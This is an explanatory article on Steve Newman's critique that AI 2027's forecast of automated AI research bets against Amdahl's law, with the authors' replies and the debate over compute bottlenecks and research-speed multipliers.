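# "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law": Steve Newman's critique and the debate over bottlenecks in automated AI research

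## Amdahl's law and the speedups that AI 2027 forecast

AI 2027 is a month-by-month scenario of how artificial intelligence might develop until machines are far more capable than people. The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit forecasting group, published it in April 2025. The same month, the software engineer Steve Newman responded with an essay, *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*. He argued that the forecast behind the scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research by up to 2,000-fold, but that the parts of research AI cannot speed up would keep the gain far below that.

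According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, wrote AI 2027 with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it in a livelier style. Steve Newman co-founded Writely, the start-up that became Google Docs, and chairs the Golden Gate Institute for AI, a think tank. He was a friendly critic, and AI 2027 thanks him for reviewing a draft. It also thanks Ryan Greenblatt, the researcher who later defended the forecast against Newman's critique, for doing the same.

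### The law

Suppose a ten-hour job consists of eight hours of writing code and two hours of waiting for a program to run. If a new tool makes the coding 100 times faster, the eight hours shrink to about five minutes, but the wait still takes two hours, so the whole job is only 4.8 times faster. Even a tool that wrote the code instantly would make the job only five times faster, because the two-hour wait would remain.

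In general, let p be the share of the original time that the improvement touches, and s the factor by which that part gets faster. A job that used to take one unit of time now takes 1 − p for the untouched part and p/s for the rest:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

As s grows without limit, p/s approaches zero and the speedup approaches 1 / (1 − p). Hill and Marty (2007), in *Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era*, state the law in this form and stress that it applies well beyond parallel computers. In one of their examples, 99% of a program can run on many processors at once. On 1,024 processors, the program runs only 91 times faster, because the other 1% now takes up about nine tenths of the running time.

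Gene Amdahl, then at IBM, made the argument without equations, and the formula came later. Amdahl (1967) observed that about 40% of the instructions computers executed were for "housekeeping", or managing data, which seemed to have to be done in sequence. He thought designers might cut that share by half, but probably not by two-thirds. He concluded that this overhead alone would limit a machine with many processors to five to seven times the speed of a sequential one.

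Under Amdahl's law, a job can become N times faster only if at most 1/N of it stays at the old pace, even if the rest takes no time. A speedup of 5 allows 20% of the work to stay at the old pace, 25 allows 4%, 250 allows 0.4%, and 2,000 allows 0.05%. In a 2,000-hour working year, those shares are ten weeks, two weeks, one day and one hour.

Amdahl's law compares two ways of completing the same fixed list of steps. In a note to the 2007 reprint of Amdahl's paper, Justin Rattner of Intel pointed out that when people use bigger machines to tackle bigger problems, the sequential share of the work can become negligible. The steps in research can also change, and a laboratory that could produce code with almost no effort might run quite different experiments. Much of the dispute over AI 2027 is about how much researchers would gain from changing their experiments in this way.

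### The forecast

In a supplement to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, estimated how long it would take to get from AI that does all the coding to AI that outclasses people at everything, with no increase in the computing power used for training. They divided the path by four milestones:

- A **superhuman coder (SC)** does the coding work of AI research. Using 5% of its computing budget, the company can run 30 times as many of these agents as it has human researchers, and each finishes coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best coder.
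- A **superhuman AI researcher (SAR)** meets the same standard for the whole job of the best human researcher, including the choice of experiments.
- A **superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR)** is further ahead again. The gap between it and the SAR is twice the gap between an AI equal to the company's median researcher and the SAR.
- An **artificial superintelligence (ASI)** is, at every cognitive task, twice as far above the best human professional as that person is above the median one.

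Each milestone has a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI software improves with the AI's help than with human researchers alone, if computing power is held roughly fixed. With a multiplier of 5, one week of work achieves what would otherwise take five weeks. Each gap between milestones has a human-only time, which is the number of years people would need to cross it without using the AI they had just built. The table gives medians, with 80% intervals in brackets. The column on unaccelerated work is 1/N from Amdahl's law and is not part of the forecast.

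| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Most work that could stay unaccelerated | Human-only time to next milestone | Projected date if SC arrives in March 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC | 5 | 20% | about 3.4 years (15% chance of zero; otherwise 4 years, 1.5 to 10) | March 2027 |
| SAR | 25 | 4% | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) |
| SIAR | 250 | 0.4% | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) |
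| ASI | 2,000 | 0.05% | – | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) |

Kokotajlo and Lifland reached the 3.4 years by considering separate cases. They thought it 15% likely that the first SC would already be an SAR, or very close to one. If it wasn't, the missing skills might need only new training environments, which would take about two years of human work. The skills might instead need environments that use much more computing power, or a scientific advance, either of which would take about five years.

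AI 2027 calculated the 19 years with a formula. It assumed that ten years' worth of research, at the 2025 pace, lies behind an AI equal to the company's median researcher, and that five more would produce an SAR. The total stock of research then grows from 10 to 15, a factor of 1.5. Since the jump from SAR to SIAR is assumed to be twice as large, the stock has to grow by that factor twice more, from 15 to about 34, which takes 19 years. The interval is so wide because the 80% range for the five-year input ran from 1 to 25 years, and the formula gives 2.3 years for an input of 1 and nearly 400 for an input of 25. The 95 years come from the same formula and a further guess that ASI is about one and a half times as far beyond the SIAR as the SIAR is beyond the SAR. AI 2027 described the top of that last interval, a million years, as probably too high.

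The three medians add up to about 117 years. Newman, who also counted the time needed to reach the SC, wrote of "well over a century" and warned that adding medians like this is sloppy statistics. The total still gives a sense of how much the multipliers have to shorten the timeline.

Lifland explained the conversion to calendar time in a 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*: if a gap would take people three years and the AI makes research five times faster, it takes three fifths of a year. Dividing each human-only time by the multiplier at the start of its gap gives 0.68, 0.76 and 0.38 years, or 1.8 in all. But the multiplier also rises along the way, since the AI keeps improving between milestones, and the simulation interpolates exponentially between the two values. Let H be the human-only time, A the multiplier at the start of a gap and B the multiplier at its end.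 If the multiplier grows by the same ratio over each equal slice of the gap, then

calendar time = (H / A) × (1 − A/B) / ln(B/A)

With the median inputs, this gives 0.34, 0.30 and 0.16 years, in line with the simulation's medians of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.16. These add up to a little under ten months, while the table puts ASI 13 months after the SC. The totals differ because medians of long-tailed distributions do not add. Either way, the total is about a year, and it does not depend much on the 2,000-fold speedup, which applies only when ASI arrives. The average speedup over the last gap is nearer 600.

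Under Amdahl's law, if just 1% of those 117 years had to go at human pace, that 1% alone would take 14 months, longer than the projected time from SC to ASI.

The dates in the table are conditional on an SC in March 2027. The scenario, in which ASI arrives that December, was a fast case, and neither author claimed that ASI was likely in 2027. Lifland, quoted in a footnote to Newman's essay, put the scenario at roughly the 80th percentile for speed, meaning a one-in-five chance of things going at least that fast. In the AXRP interview, he recalled that his median for the SC was 2030 when the scenario was published. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the forecast in December 2025. It predicts full automation of coding about three to five years later and a slower median takeoff.

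### From 100x coding to 5x research

Kokotajlo and Lifland worked out the lowest multiplier in the most detail, and it is the easiest to compare with Amdahl's law. They split AI research into choosing experiments (having ideas, ranking them, interpreting results) and implementing them. An SC takes over the implementation, while human scientists still do most of the choosing. By definition, it codes at least 30 times faster than the best human. There are also far more copies of it than there were human coders, all as good as the best, so Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that coding becomes about 100 times faster.

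They then conceded that research as a whole would speed up by much less than a factor of 100, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run, discuss the results and decide what to try next. The speedup would come from using code that is easy to produce to get more out of scarce computing power.

The largest part of it comes from concentrating chips on one project. An AI company normally runs several projects at once, because a team that had all the chips would leave them idle, or doing something unimportant, whenever it stopped to write code. Raising the top team's share from 20% to 100% might therefore speed it up by a factor of only 1.5 instead of five. Once coding takes almost no time, the team can launch its next experiment soon after the last one ends, and its speedup could approach the full factor of five. For research overall, Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed a gain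 of a factor of 1.5 to 3.

Teams could also look for smaller versions of their experiments and put more effort into work that needs little computing power (a factor of 1.2 to 2). They could waste less computing power (another 1.2 to 2). At frontier companies, even medium-sized experiments commonly run overnight with nobody watching, whereas an SC could check each one for bugs beforehand, monitor it live and stop it once the result was clear. Experiments could also test several variables at once or rule out more confounders (1.1 to 1.5). AI 2027 then applies a small penalty, a factor of 0.8 to 1, because copies of one AI share the same blind spots.

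These factors multiply to 5.8, with a 90% interval of 3.4 to 10. The product would be 1.9 if every factor were at the bottom of its range and 18 if every factor were at the top. Kokotajlo and Lifland settled on 5. An SC would also help a little with choosing experiments, which would raise the estimate, but the same method gave an implausibly high figure when they extended it to the SAR. They called the result "just a guess".

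Under Amdahl's law alone, 100x faster coding would make research five times faster only if coding took up about 81% of the work. If it took up half, the speedup would be just under 2x. Kokotajlo and Lifland did not need to estimate coding's share, because none of their factors measures hours saved on coding. Each factor represents a change in how the laboratory uses its chips once coding is much faster. Their 5x estimate therefore does not violate Amdahl's law, which limits the time saved on an unchanged job.

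The estimate relies heavily on the guessed factors being independent, and they probably overlap. For instance, stopping an experiment early saves little if it is already very short. Kokotajlo and Lifland had some evidence of this problem from an earlier survey, in which five current or former employees of frontier AI companies considered an even larger boost to their workforce. The respondents' estimates for the separate factors multiplied to about 14 on average, but their direct estimates of the overall speedup averaged about 5. Multiplying separate estimates therefore seems to overstate the overall speedup.

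For the SC, the two calculations differ by a factor of two or three, and reasonable guesses about how laboratories work could close much of that gap. But Kokotajlo and Lifland based the multipliers of 250 and 2,000 mainly on the idea that AI would become far better than people at choosing experiments. They had also used this idea to answer the Amdahl's law objection in advance, and Newman did not accept it.

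## Newman's objections and the replies, April and May 2025

In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, posted on the discussion site LessWrong, Newman gave four reasons to think AI 2027's forecast was too fast. AI research involves many more kinds of work than the forecast considers, and Amdahl's law limits the gain from speeding up only some of them. The evidence about what AI can do comes from narrow tests, and big projects overrun. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Greenblatt replied in the comments. The exchange changed Newman's mind about how Amdahl's law applies, but he still doubted the forecast.

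### Work the forecast leaves out

Newman pointed out that, besides choosing and implementing experiments, AI companies collect and clean data, design tests, manage large training runs, evaluate safety and try out new models informally. He expected the list to grow, because training an AI in legal analysis or business planning may require special data and grading methods, as well as help from experts. Some of this work will be harder to automate than the rest. He argued that if subjective answers turn out to be hard to grade, a company can't quickly improve its models at giving them, however fast its other research goes.

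Lifland replied that the progress multiplier was meant to cover everything that researchers and engineers at AI companies now do to make AI better at AI research. He would treat data collection separately. He admitted that he hadn't put much effort into defining the range of activities, which he thought mattered less than Newman supposed. He had spent time listing the sub-tasks of AI research while preparing the scenario and hadn't found it very useful. He also pointed to a breakdown by the research group Epoch AI, but Newman objected that it covered only the cycle of designing, running and analyzing experiments.

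A commenter called roottwo tried to fill the gap with a list of six kinds of work: research on algorithms, engineering, data, safety, turning models into products, and physical infrastructure. A company that only wants to improve its models internally can perhaps set products and safety aside, and Lifland had already set aside data. Of the remaining three, infrastructure is the only one an AI researcher plainly couldn't handle alone, since someone has to replace failed chips and cables. The forecast holds computing power roughly fixed, so it doesn't require new data centers, only that the existing ones keep running.

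None of this shows how much the omitted work would slow research down. Even a task that is impossible to automate may slow research only a little if researchers can manage with less of it.

### Can better experiments make up for slow work?

Kokotajlo and Lifland had prepared a reply to the Amdahl's law objection before Newman wrote. They imagined a critic who says that if some task takes 10% of researchers' time and AI doesn't speed it up, research can't go more than ten times faster. They responded with the example of an AI that is far better than people at choosing experiments but worse at implementing them. They argued that this AI could more than double the pace of research by choosing much better experiments, even if implementation took half of researchers' time and got no faster.

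A made-up example shows why this is possible. Suppose a discovery normally takes 100 experiments, and each needs one day to choose and one day to implement, for a total of 200 days. If an AI chooses instantly but no better than people do, 100 days of implementation remain and the project is twice as fast, which is the limit under Amdahl's law. If the AI also chooses so well that 20 experiments are enough, the project takes only 20 days and is ten times as fast, even though each experiment still takes a day to implement.

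If better choices cut the number of experiments by a factor of k, the formula for Amdahl's law becomes

speedup = k / ((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is again the share of the work that AI speeds up and s is the factor by which it does so. Kokotajlo and Lifland drew the general conclusion that choosing experiments N times as valuable multiplies the pace of progress by N, regardless of the rest of the research process.

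Newman rejected that last step. AI research consists of many different activities, he wrote, and overall progress isn't simply the product of progress in each. The formula above assumes that all the work shrinks in proportion to the number of experiments, and some of it might not. Collecting ratings from human experts, for example, could take just as long for 20 experiments as for 100. Let f be the share of the original work that neither speed nor better choices can reduce, and let everything else go K times faster by any combination of the two. Then

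speedup = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/K)

By Amdahl's law, if f is 1%, the speedup stays below 100 however large K becomes. So the advance reply proves that a slow task need not be a bottleneck, but it leaves open whether some tasks will be bottlenecks.

Newman thought the size of the forecast speedups made this likely. In his experience, engineers who optimize a system often run into Amdahl's law at speedups as small as a factor of two. He called forecasting a factor of 2,000 "pricing to perfection", because any task that AI could neither speed up nor work around would reduce the overall speedup.

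He also doubted that AI would learn to choose experiments early enough to help. He expected AI to learn to implement experiments well before it learned to choose them, so an AI with many weaknesses would probably lack the skill it needed to compensate for them. Lifland disagreed, citing early signs that AI could learn research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from their results. But he conceded that Newman's objection was more sophisticated than the one he had answered in advance, whose proponents had ignored the possibility of changing the mix of tasks.

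### Two hundred activities

Another commenter suggested that Amdahl's law might work in AI's favor. Perhaps human research is slow because people are especially bad at one crucial part of it. Suppose 199 activities would each take people a year and one would take them 100 years. An AI that was half as good as people at the 199, but 100 times better at the remaining one, could finish in two years.

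Newman answered that real AI research doesn't depend so heavily on a single task, and asked which task it would be. He offered a different example, in which AI research consists of 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work. AI becomes vastly better than people at 150 of them and moderately better at 40, but gives no real help with the last ten. Those ten make up at least 1% of the work, so research can go at most 100 times faster.

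The speedup would reach the cap of 100 only if the other 190 activities took no time. If the 40 middling activities make up another 4% of the work and go ten times faster, they still take 0.4% of the original time, and the speedup falls to about 71 even if the other 150 are instant. If all 200 activities are equally large, the ten slow ones make up 5% of the work and the cap is 20, below the multiplier of 25 that AI 2027 assigned to the superhuman AI researcher (SAR). Newman called the example oversimplified, because excellent choices of experiments could make up for some of the slow work.

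One of Greenblatt's two answers was that an AI with ten such weaknesses would not be an SAR, because an SAR by definition does the whole job, including any task that would otherwise hold the work up. He suggested reading every milestone as a claim about the AI's weakest relevant skill. One of the forecast's authors thought this slightly too strong, because an SAR might be a little worse than people at a few things. They settled on a looser test, under which adding human researchers to the AI workforce should make a negligible difference.

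Greenblatt also replied that an SAR works 30 times faster than the best human researcher. Even if it is only as good as people at the ten difficult activities, and extra copies don't help, it finishes them in a thirtieth of the time. These activities would then take 0.033% of the original research time instead of 1%, which would raise the cap on the speedup from 100 to 3,000. He added that when research in AI 2027 is going 1,000 times faster, the AIs are running at 100 times human speed, which would put the cap at 10,000.

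Even with a cap of 3,000, and with the ten activities going 30 times faster, the other 99% of the work would have to go about 5,900 times faster to reach an overall speedup of 2,000. For an overall speedup of 250, it would have to go about 270 times faster. Greenblatt's arithmetic removes the obstacle in Newman's example, but it doesn't explain how the rest of the work would speed up that much.

Newman replied that speed is little use without competence. Large numbers of fast AIs that choose bad experiments might be almost useless, and people would still have to choose the experiments. He had used "no uplift" to mean tasks at which AI is so poor that neither speed nor numbers makes it useful, although he acknowledged that AI can sometimes trade speed for quality by producing many answers and picking the best. Greenblatt said this might well be true of earlier systems, but not of an SAR, which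 is by definition at least as good as the best researchers. Once AI can do all the thinking, he argued, any remaining objection has to be about something other than thinking, chiefly computing power.

Kokotajlo agreed with Greenblatt and thought the forecast had taken such bottlenecks into account, but stressed that he and Lifland were very uncertain. Newman accepted that his argument had depended mainly on a misunderstanding of the milestones. He had taken "AI researcher" to mean someone with that job title, whereas many people who help build a model have other jobs. He was startled when Greenblatt said that an SAR would have to beat people "at basically everything except vision". Greenblatt then softened this, saying that an SAR would probably need to be better than the best human experts at the central parts of AI research and competitive with them at nearly everything else.

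### Where the objection goes

The reply from the definition is valid but incomplete. If an AI can do every part of the job, no part is left for people to do slowly. But a broader definition makes the SAR harder to build, and people would have to build it with the help of less complete AIs. Greenblatt suspected that Newman's real disagreement was with the human-only times between milestones, and Newman agreed. He thought 1.5 to 10 years of human work was an unreasonably short estimate for getting from the superhuman coder (SC) to the SAR if the SAR had to cover everything involved in making better models.

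Under the forecast's method, the research speed multiplier rises from 5 to 25 on the way from SC to SAR, so each year of human-only time takes about 36 days. If humans alone would need 20 years to cross the gap instead of 3.4, crossing it would take two years instead of about four months. If the SC also sped research up by a factor of only 2 instead of 5, it would take about 3.6 years.

Newman had reason to question the SC's multiplier too, because the SC by definition does only the coding. Amdahl's law still applies to the work people do at that stage, and Greenblatt granted that the variety of tasks matters there, though he doubted that it would change the overall result much. In *When Decades Become Days*, a later Second Thoughts essay for general readers, Newman argued that even automating 80% of engineers' work would speed up research by much less than a factor of five. Making staff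 five times as productive doesn't provide five times the chips or data. AI would have to automate much more than 80% of the work to reach a fivefold speedup, or bring some other advantage, such as better research taste.

The definitional reply thus moves the objection to an earlier period. It is hard to tell how far AI 2027 had already allowed for the difficulty. Kokotajlo and Lifland had given a wide interval for the human-only time, but they had not listed the skills an SAR would need. Lifland's admission about the range of activities suggests that they did not have Newman's longer list in mind when they estimated the time.

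Greenblatt thought the forecast's multipliers were too high and its human-only times somewhat too long. On balance, he expected a somewhat slower takeoff than AI 2027 predicted, with a substantial chance of a much slower one. Newman found this view quite plausible.

### Narrow tests and uneven skills

Newman's third objection concerned the evidence for AI's abilities. The forecast relied on tests such as HCAST and RE-Bench, which are mostly self-contained tasks in software and AI research. Developers can most easily train AI on tasks that are easy to score, so these tests may show AI at its best. They provide little evidence about research taste, and Newman saw a large gap between AI's benchmark scores and its usefulness in real work.

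Lifland pointed out that the forecast allowed for this gap. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) gave overall median dates for the SC of 2028, 2030 and 2033 from different forecasters. One of its models started from the date when AI would master RE-Bench and added time for the further skills needed in real projects. Newman added up the medians for those extra steps and got between 30 and 75 months, depending on the forecaster. The allowance was therefore substantial, but it consisted of guesses about skills that the tests don't measure. Greenblatt added that the objection affects the date of the SC rather than the speed of progress after it. Newman thought it indirectly affected both, because tidy tests shape people's intuitions about how quickly AI will acquire other skills.

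How much the gap matters depends on how jagged AI's capabilities will be, meaning how far AI can surpass people at some tasks while remaining worse at others. Lifland expected these capabilities to even out. A program that takes a few hours to write is easy to check, so it is easy to train AI to write one. It is harder to train AI for projects that take months, even in coding, because the goals are often vague and there may be no good way to score the intermediate steps. An AI that could handle such projects would need to plan, make judgment calls and notice when it was on the wrong track. Lifland thought these skills would carry over to other work, and that an AI which learned from very little data could quickly pick up any specialist knowledge it lacked. He also regarded research taste as fairly general, and asked Newman to name parts of it that AI might learn at very different rates.

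His argument makes a lopsided SC less likely, but also implies that an SC is harder to build. Newman concluded that an AI able to do months of open-ended engineering would be close to general human-level AI, and that developers would have to create it without an SC's help. He also saw no guarantee that judgment learned in large coding projects would transfer. He noted in Second Thoughts that AI had long surpassed the average radiologist at a range of image-analysis tasks but wasn't ready to do a radiologist's job.

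The same disagreement came up in June 2025 on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by the pseudonymous physicist titotal (2025), had criticized the calculations behind the forecast date of the SC. In the comments, a user named akash worried that AI might learn to solve software tasks with clear feedback but struggle with open-ended ones, in which case AI 2027 was predicting only a weaker kind of superhuman coder. Greenblatt replied that the forecast meant an AI that could automate even messy, open-ended research engineering, so the SC would not have arrived until AI could do that. He conceded that the forecast's allowance for the difference between tidy and messy tasks might be too small. As with the SAR, the definition means that the objection leaves the arrival date uncertain but does not affect the multiplier.

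### Projects that overrun

Newman's last objection was Hofstadter's law, the half-joking rule that a project always takes longer than you expect, even when you allow for Hofstadter's law. He thought it would apply to a task as complex as building superintelligence, especially when the forecast reduced it to a few milestones.

Kokotajlo said the law was basically the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's plans will take. To the extent that making the forecast resembled planning, he thought the criticism was reasonable and that he probably had a bias to correct. Greenblatt answered that the multiplier compares research with AI to research without it, so anything that delays both equally cancels out. Overruns could still lengthen the human-only times, but those were already long. Newman objected that some delays would affect only the AI-assisted project. For example,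 a company might take time to adopt a new AI throughout the organization, though he granted that this delay might be trivial inside an AI company.

Lifland cited his own forecasts as a reason not to add extra time for overruns. Three years earlier, his median date for artificial general intelligence had been around 2060. It had since moved to about 2031, partly because AI had done better on benchmarks and in the real world than he had predicted. Adding extra time would have put his earlier forecast even further from his current one. Newman accepted this as a legitimate reason to discount Hofstadter's law. He still suspected that recent progress had also revealed how many details remained between current AI and general intelligence, but said he had no real evidence for this.

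### What Newman kept, and what he proposed to watch

In a follow-up post, Newman withdrew his claim that Amdahl's law would limit the speedup once AI had reached each milestone. He still found the very large speedups hard to believe, but acknowledged that this might be a failure of intuition. He replaced most of his original objections with two questions that he now considered central to the dispute. The first was how fast AI would improve at messy tasks, where success is hard to verify. The second was whether AI could deliver the forecast speedups at each stage while the supplies of computing power, real-world data and human experts stayed roughly fixed.

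*When Decades Become Days* shows what the largest speedup might involve. Newman put it at 2,500, slightly above the forecast's 2,000, and treated it as the product of four improvements: AI would choose experiments 10 times better, learn 5 times more from each, avoid bugs that would have wasted half of them, and use 1/25 of the computing power for each. He thought any one of these would be a remarkable achievement.

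The essay also put more weight on feedback from the real world. When the self-driving car company Waymo rented a parking lot beside two apartment buildings in San Francisco, its idle cars honked at one another in the middle of the night, which nobody on the development team seems to have foreseen. AI 2027's pace would leave little time for such discoveries, so AI would have to become superhuman at biology with limited input from biologists, and at business strategy without much chance to run a business. This objection is stronger against the forecast for artificial superintelligence, which has to excel at every cognitive task, than against the forecast for the SAR, which can do most of its work on the company's own computers.

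Newman's original post had proposed some signs to watch for. AI could already speed up a few tasks enormously, such as coding simple video games, so he wanted to know how broad the gains would become. He suggested measuring the percentage of AI research tasks going 1.1, 1.5 or 2 times faster. Modest gains across a steadily growing range of tasks would suggest that bottlenecks weren't limiting progress. If large gains stayed confined to the same few tasks, or if people had to supervise AI as closely as before, the forecast was probably too optimistic. He also wanted to compare AI's usefulness in AI research with its usefulness in other jobs, to help estimate how far a superintelligent AI researcher would be from superintelligence in general.

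For a starting point, Lifland cited a late-2024 survey in which four researchers at leading AI companies gave a median progress multiplier of 1.15. He himself estimated about 1.1 for the spring of 2025.

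## Whether computing power is the real bottleneck

By definition, a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) can do all the thinking in AI research, so slow human work would no longer delay the research. But researchers also test their ideas by training and running models, which takes chips. AI 2027 assumes a roughly fixed supply of chips, so a company with a vastly larger workforce would have no more computing power for experiments ("experiment compute") than before. Whether compute would then be the bottleneck was one of two questions Newman still had at the end of the April exchange, and it was the main subject of the dispute from May 2025 on.

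### How AI 2027 arrived at 25x

Kokotajlo and Lifland included the shortage of chips in their estimate for the SAR. They imagined replacing everyone at the company with a digital copy who works 30 times faster. The chips don't get faster, so each copy has 1/30 as much computing power per hour of its own working time.

Kokotajlo and Lifland used informal polls to estimate how much a cut in computing power would slow research. The median answer from six AI safety researchers on Slack was that they would progress at 60% of their usual pace with a tenth of their computing power. Their answers ranged from 20% to 100%. A Twitter poll drew 185 responses, but it asked only about having ten times more computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered the 60% to 40% because frontier companies do more compute-intensive research than the respondents probably did. For a thirtyfold cut they estimated 22%,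 and 30 times 22% is about 7.

If every tenfold cut has the same proportional effect, the 40% figure actually implies 26% for a thirtyfold cut, and a speedup of about 8. That discrepancy is small compared with the uncertainty in the 40% figure. The Slack poll's median of 60% would give a speedup of 14, and its lowest answer would give less than 3.

They then made three adjustments:

- **More copies (3x).** A workforce 30 times larger could design and monitor experiments more carefully, or work on theory that needs few chips.
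- **Higher quality (2.5x).** Every SAR is as good as the best researcher. Eight friends of the authors who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind gave a median estimate that a company staffed entirely by its best people would progress 6.25 times faster than one staffed by its median people. Real companies already have some of the best people, so Kokotajlo and Lifland counted half of this gain in multiplicative terms, which is the square root of 6.25.
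- **Less diversity (0.25x to 0.95x).** Copies of one AI share blind spots. The middle of this range is about a half.

The product is 26, with a 90% interval of 8 to 139.

A second method gave 24. It started from the survey of five frontier-company employees, who thought that 30 copies of each colleague, working 30 times faster, would speed up overall AI progress about fivefold. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this, because about half of current progress comes from larger training runs rather than better software, and multiplied by the same 2.5 for quality. The close match between 24 and 26 is weaker confirmation than it seems, because both methods use the 2.5, which rests on eight people's guesses. A third method, which extended the list of separate gains they had used for the superhuman coder, gave 417. They thought this was too high and settled on 25.

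### The slow corporation

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland (2025) tried to reach an estimate without adding up factors. It is hard to imagine how much a vastly better workforce would achieve, so they began with a worse one. They compared three imaginary companies that have the same total computing power, measured in H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip.

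| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Median at a frontier AI company | Similar to a frontier company that has expanded rapidly | Equal to the world's 100 best |
| H100s | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing power | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years |

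NormalCorp resembles a future AI company with human staff. AutomatedCorp represents the same company after full automation, when its AI researchers get through 50 years of work in one calendar year. Greenblatt and Lifland guessed that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp did in its week. If having that much less labor slows progress by a factor of ten, they argued, the similar step up to AutomatedCorp should speed it up by at least roughly the same factor. Their best guess was a speedup of about 20 times.

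Greenblatt and Lifland defended the symmetry by imagining aliens who have similar chips but think 50 times slower than people, and whose researchers are only as good as our median. For the aliens, moving from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp would be much like our moving from SlowCorp to NormalCorp. They argued that we should expect a similar gain from our own move to AutomatedCorp, unless we have specific evidence that human researchers are near the point where more thinking stops helping. Because large teams are harder to coordinate, they gave SlowCorp a fifth as many staff as NormalCorp, and AutomatedCorp 50 times as many.

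A commenter objected that SlowCorp's troubles come partly from the sudden change. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips per researcher and can't finish an ordinary large training run in a week. AI companies have adapted their methods to today's mix of labor and computing power, so a company suddenly given a very different mix would struggle. If SlowCorp had always worked under these conditions, it would have automated more of its experiments and designed training runs that finish in a day. It would then lose less than a factor of ten, and we should infer a smaller gain for AutomatedCorp, though the commenter had no idea how much smaller.

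Greenblatt and Lifland had discussed a similar worry using the example of a farm, which would grow much less wheat with 100 times less water but would hardly benefit from 100 times more. They doubted that AI research was at such a point with computing power, which had grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, the image-recognition network of 2012. The commenter replied that researchers had had years to adapt to this growth, but granted that AutomatedCorp would have time to adapt too, since its staff think so fast. The objection therefore weakens the inference from SlowCorp but is not a reason to expect AutomatedCorp to be slow.

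### Experiments near frontier scale

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, thought the comparison with AlexNet didn't address the stronger form of the bottleneck view, in which progress may be limited by the number of experiments a company can run near the scale of its largest models. That number hasn't risen, because the largest training runs have grown along with the supply of chips. The history of AI therefore doesn't show what happens when labor becomes plentiful relative to the number of such experiments. In the comments on the thought experiment, Davidson asked whether anyone could have developed reasoning models or tool use by experimenting on models the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019. Models that small may be too weak to show whether such ideas work.

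Greenblatt said he didn't fully understand this view, but offered a tentative reply. A company could aim for a smaller model, cutting the size of its planned training run about a thousandfold so that it could run many experiments near the new scale. This would set the company back by the equivalent of a little over four years of ordinary algorithmic progress, but if research then went 20 times faster, it would make up the loss in about ten weeks. Davidson thought the strategy was plausible.

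Another commenter pointed out that many ideas work in small models but fail or do harm in large ones, and guessed that companies usually test new training methods within a factor of 100 of the final scale. Greenblatt answered that if this view were true in its strong form, all past discoveries would be useless for much larger future systems, yet researchers still use transformers and other methods they developed at smaller scales. The commenter agreed that the gains accumulate, but thought finding new ones takes ever more resources. Josephson (2025) likewise reported in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the improvements that help most at large scale take the most computing power to find and confirm.

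More recent evidence supports the same conclusion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that better pretraining algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 2.5 a year at frontier scale, but only 1.5 at small scale. If better algorithms help mainly in larger training runs, finding them faster helps less when the runs can't grow. A company that followed Greenblatt's plan would also be working at small scale, where algorithms have improved more slowly, though by these estimates still almost half as fast as at frontier scale.

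In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2025) had already given a reason to doubt that near-frontier experiments are essential. Davidson pointed out that the largest training runs had grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments than ten years earlier, but algorithmic progress hadn't slowed.

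### Amdahl's law as a special case

Economists have a standard formula for how well one input can replace another, the production function with constant elasticity of substitution. Let K be computing power and L be research labor, each measured relative to today's level, so that both start at 1. Then

pace of progress = (αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here α is the weight on computing power, and ρ measures how easily computing power and labor can replace each other. The elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), is the percentage by which a cost-minimizing company changes its ratio of computing power to labor when their relative price changes by 1%.

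If ρ is −1, the elasticity is 0.5. With computing power fixed at K = 1, the formula becomes

pace of progress = 1 / (α + (1 − α)/L)

This is exactly Amdahl's law, where α is the share of work that stays at the old pace, L is the speedup of the rest, and the ceiling is 1/α. For other negative values of ρ, the ceiling is α^(1/ρ), which rises steeply as ρ approaches zero. At zero, the formula becomes K^α × L^(1−α), which has no ceiling. If ρ is positive, labor can replace computing power even more easily.

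The table shows how much this matters. The SAR workforce has 30 times as many researchers, each 30 times faster, which is 900 times the labor if more copies help as much as more speed. The table weights computing power and labor equally, as Davidson does.

| ρ | Elasticity | Pace with 900 times the labor | Ceiling with unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (Amdahl's law) | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
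| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 17 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 30 | none |

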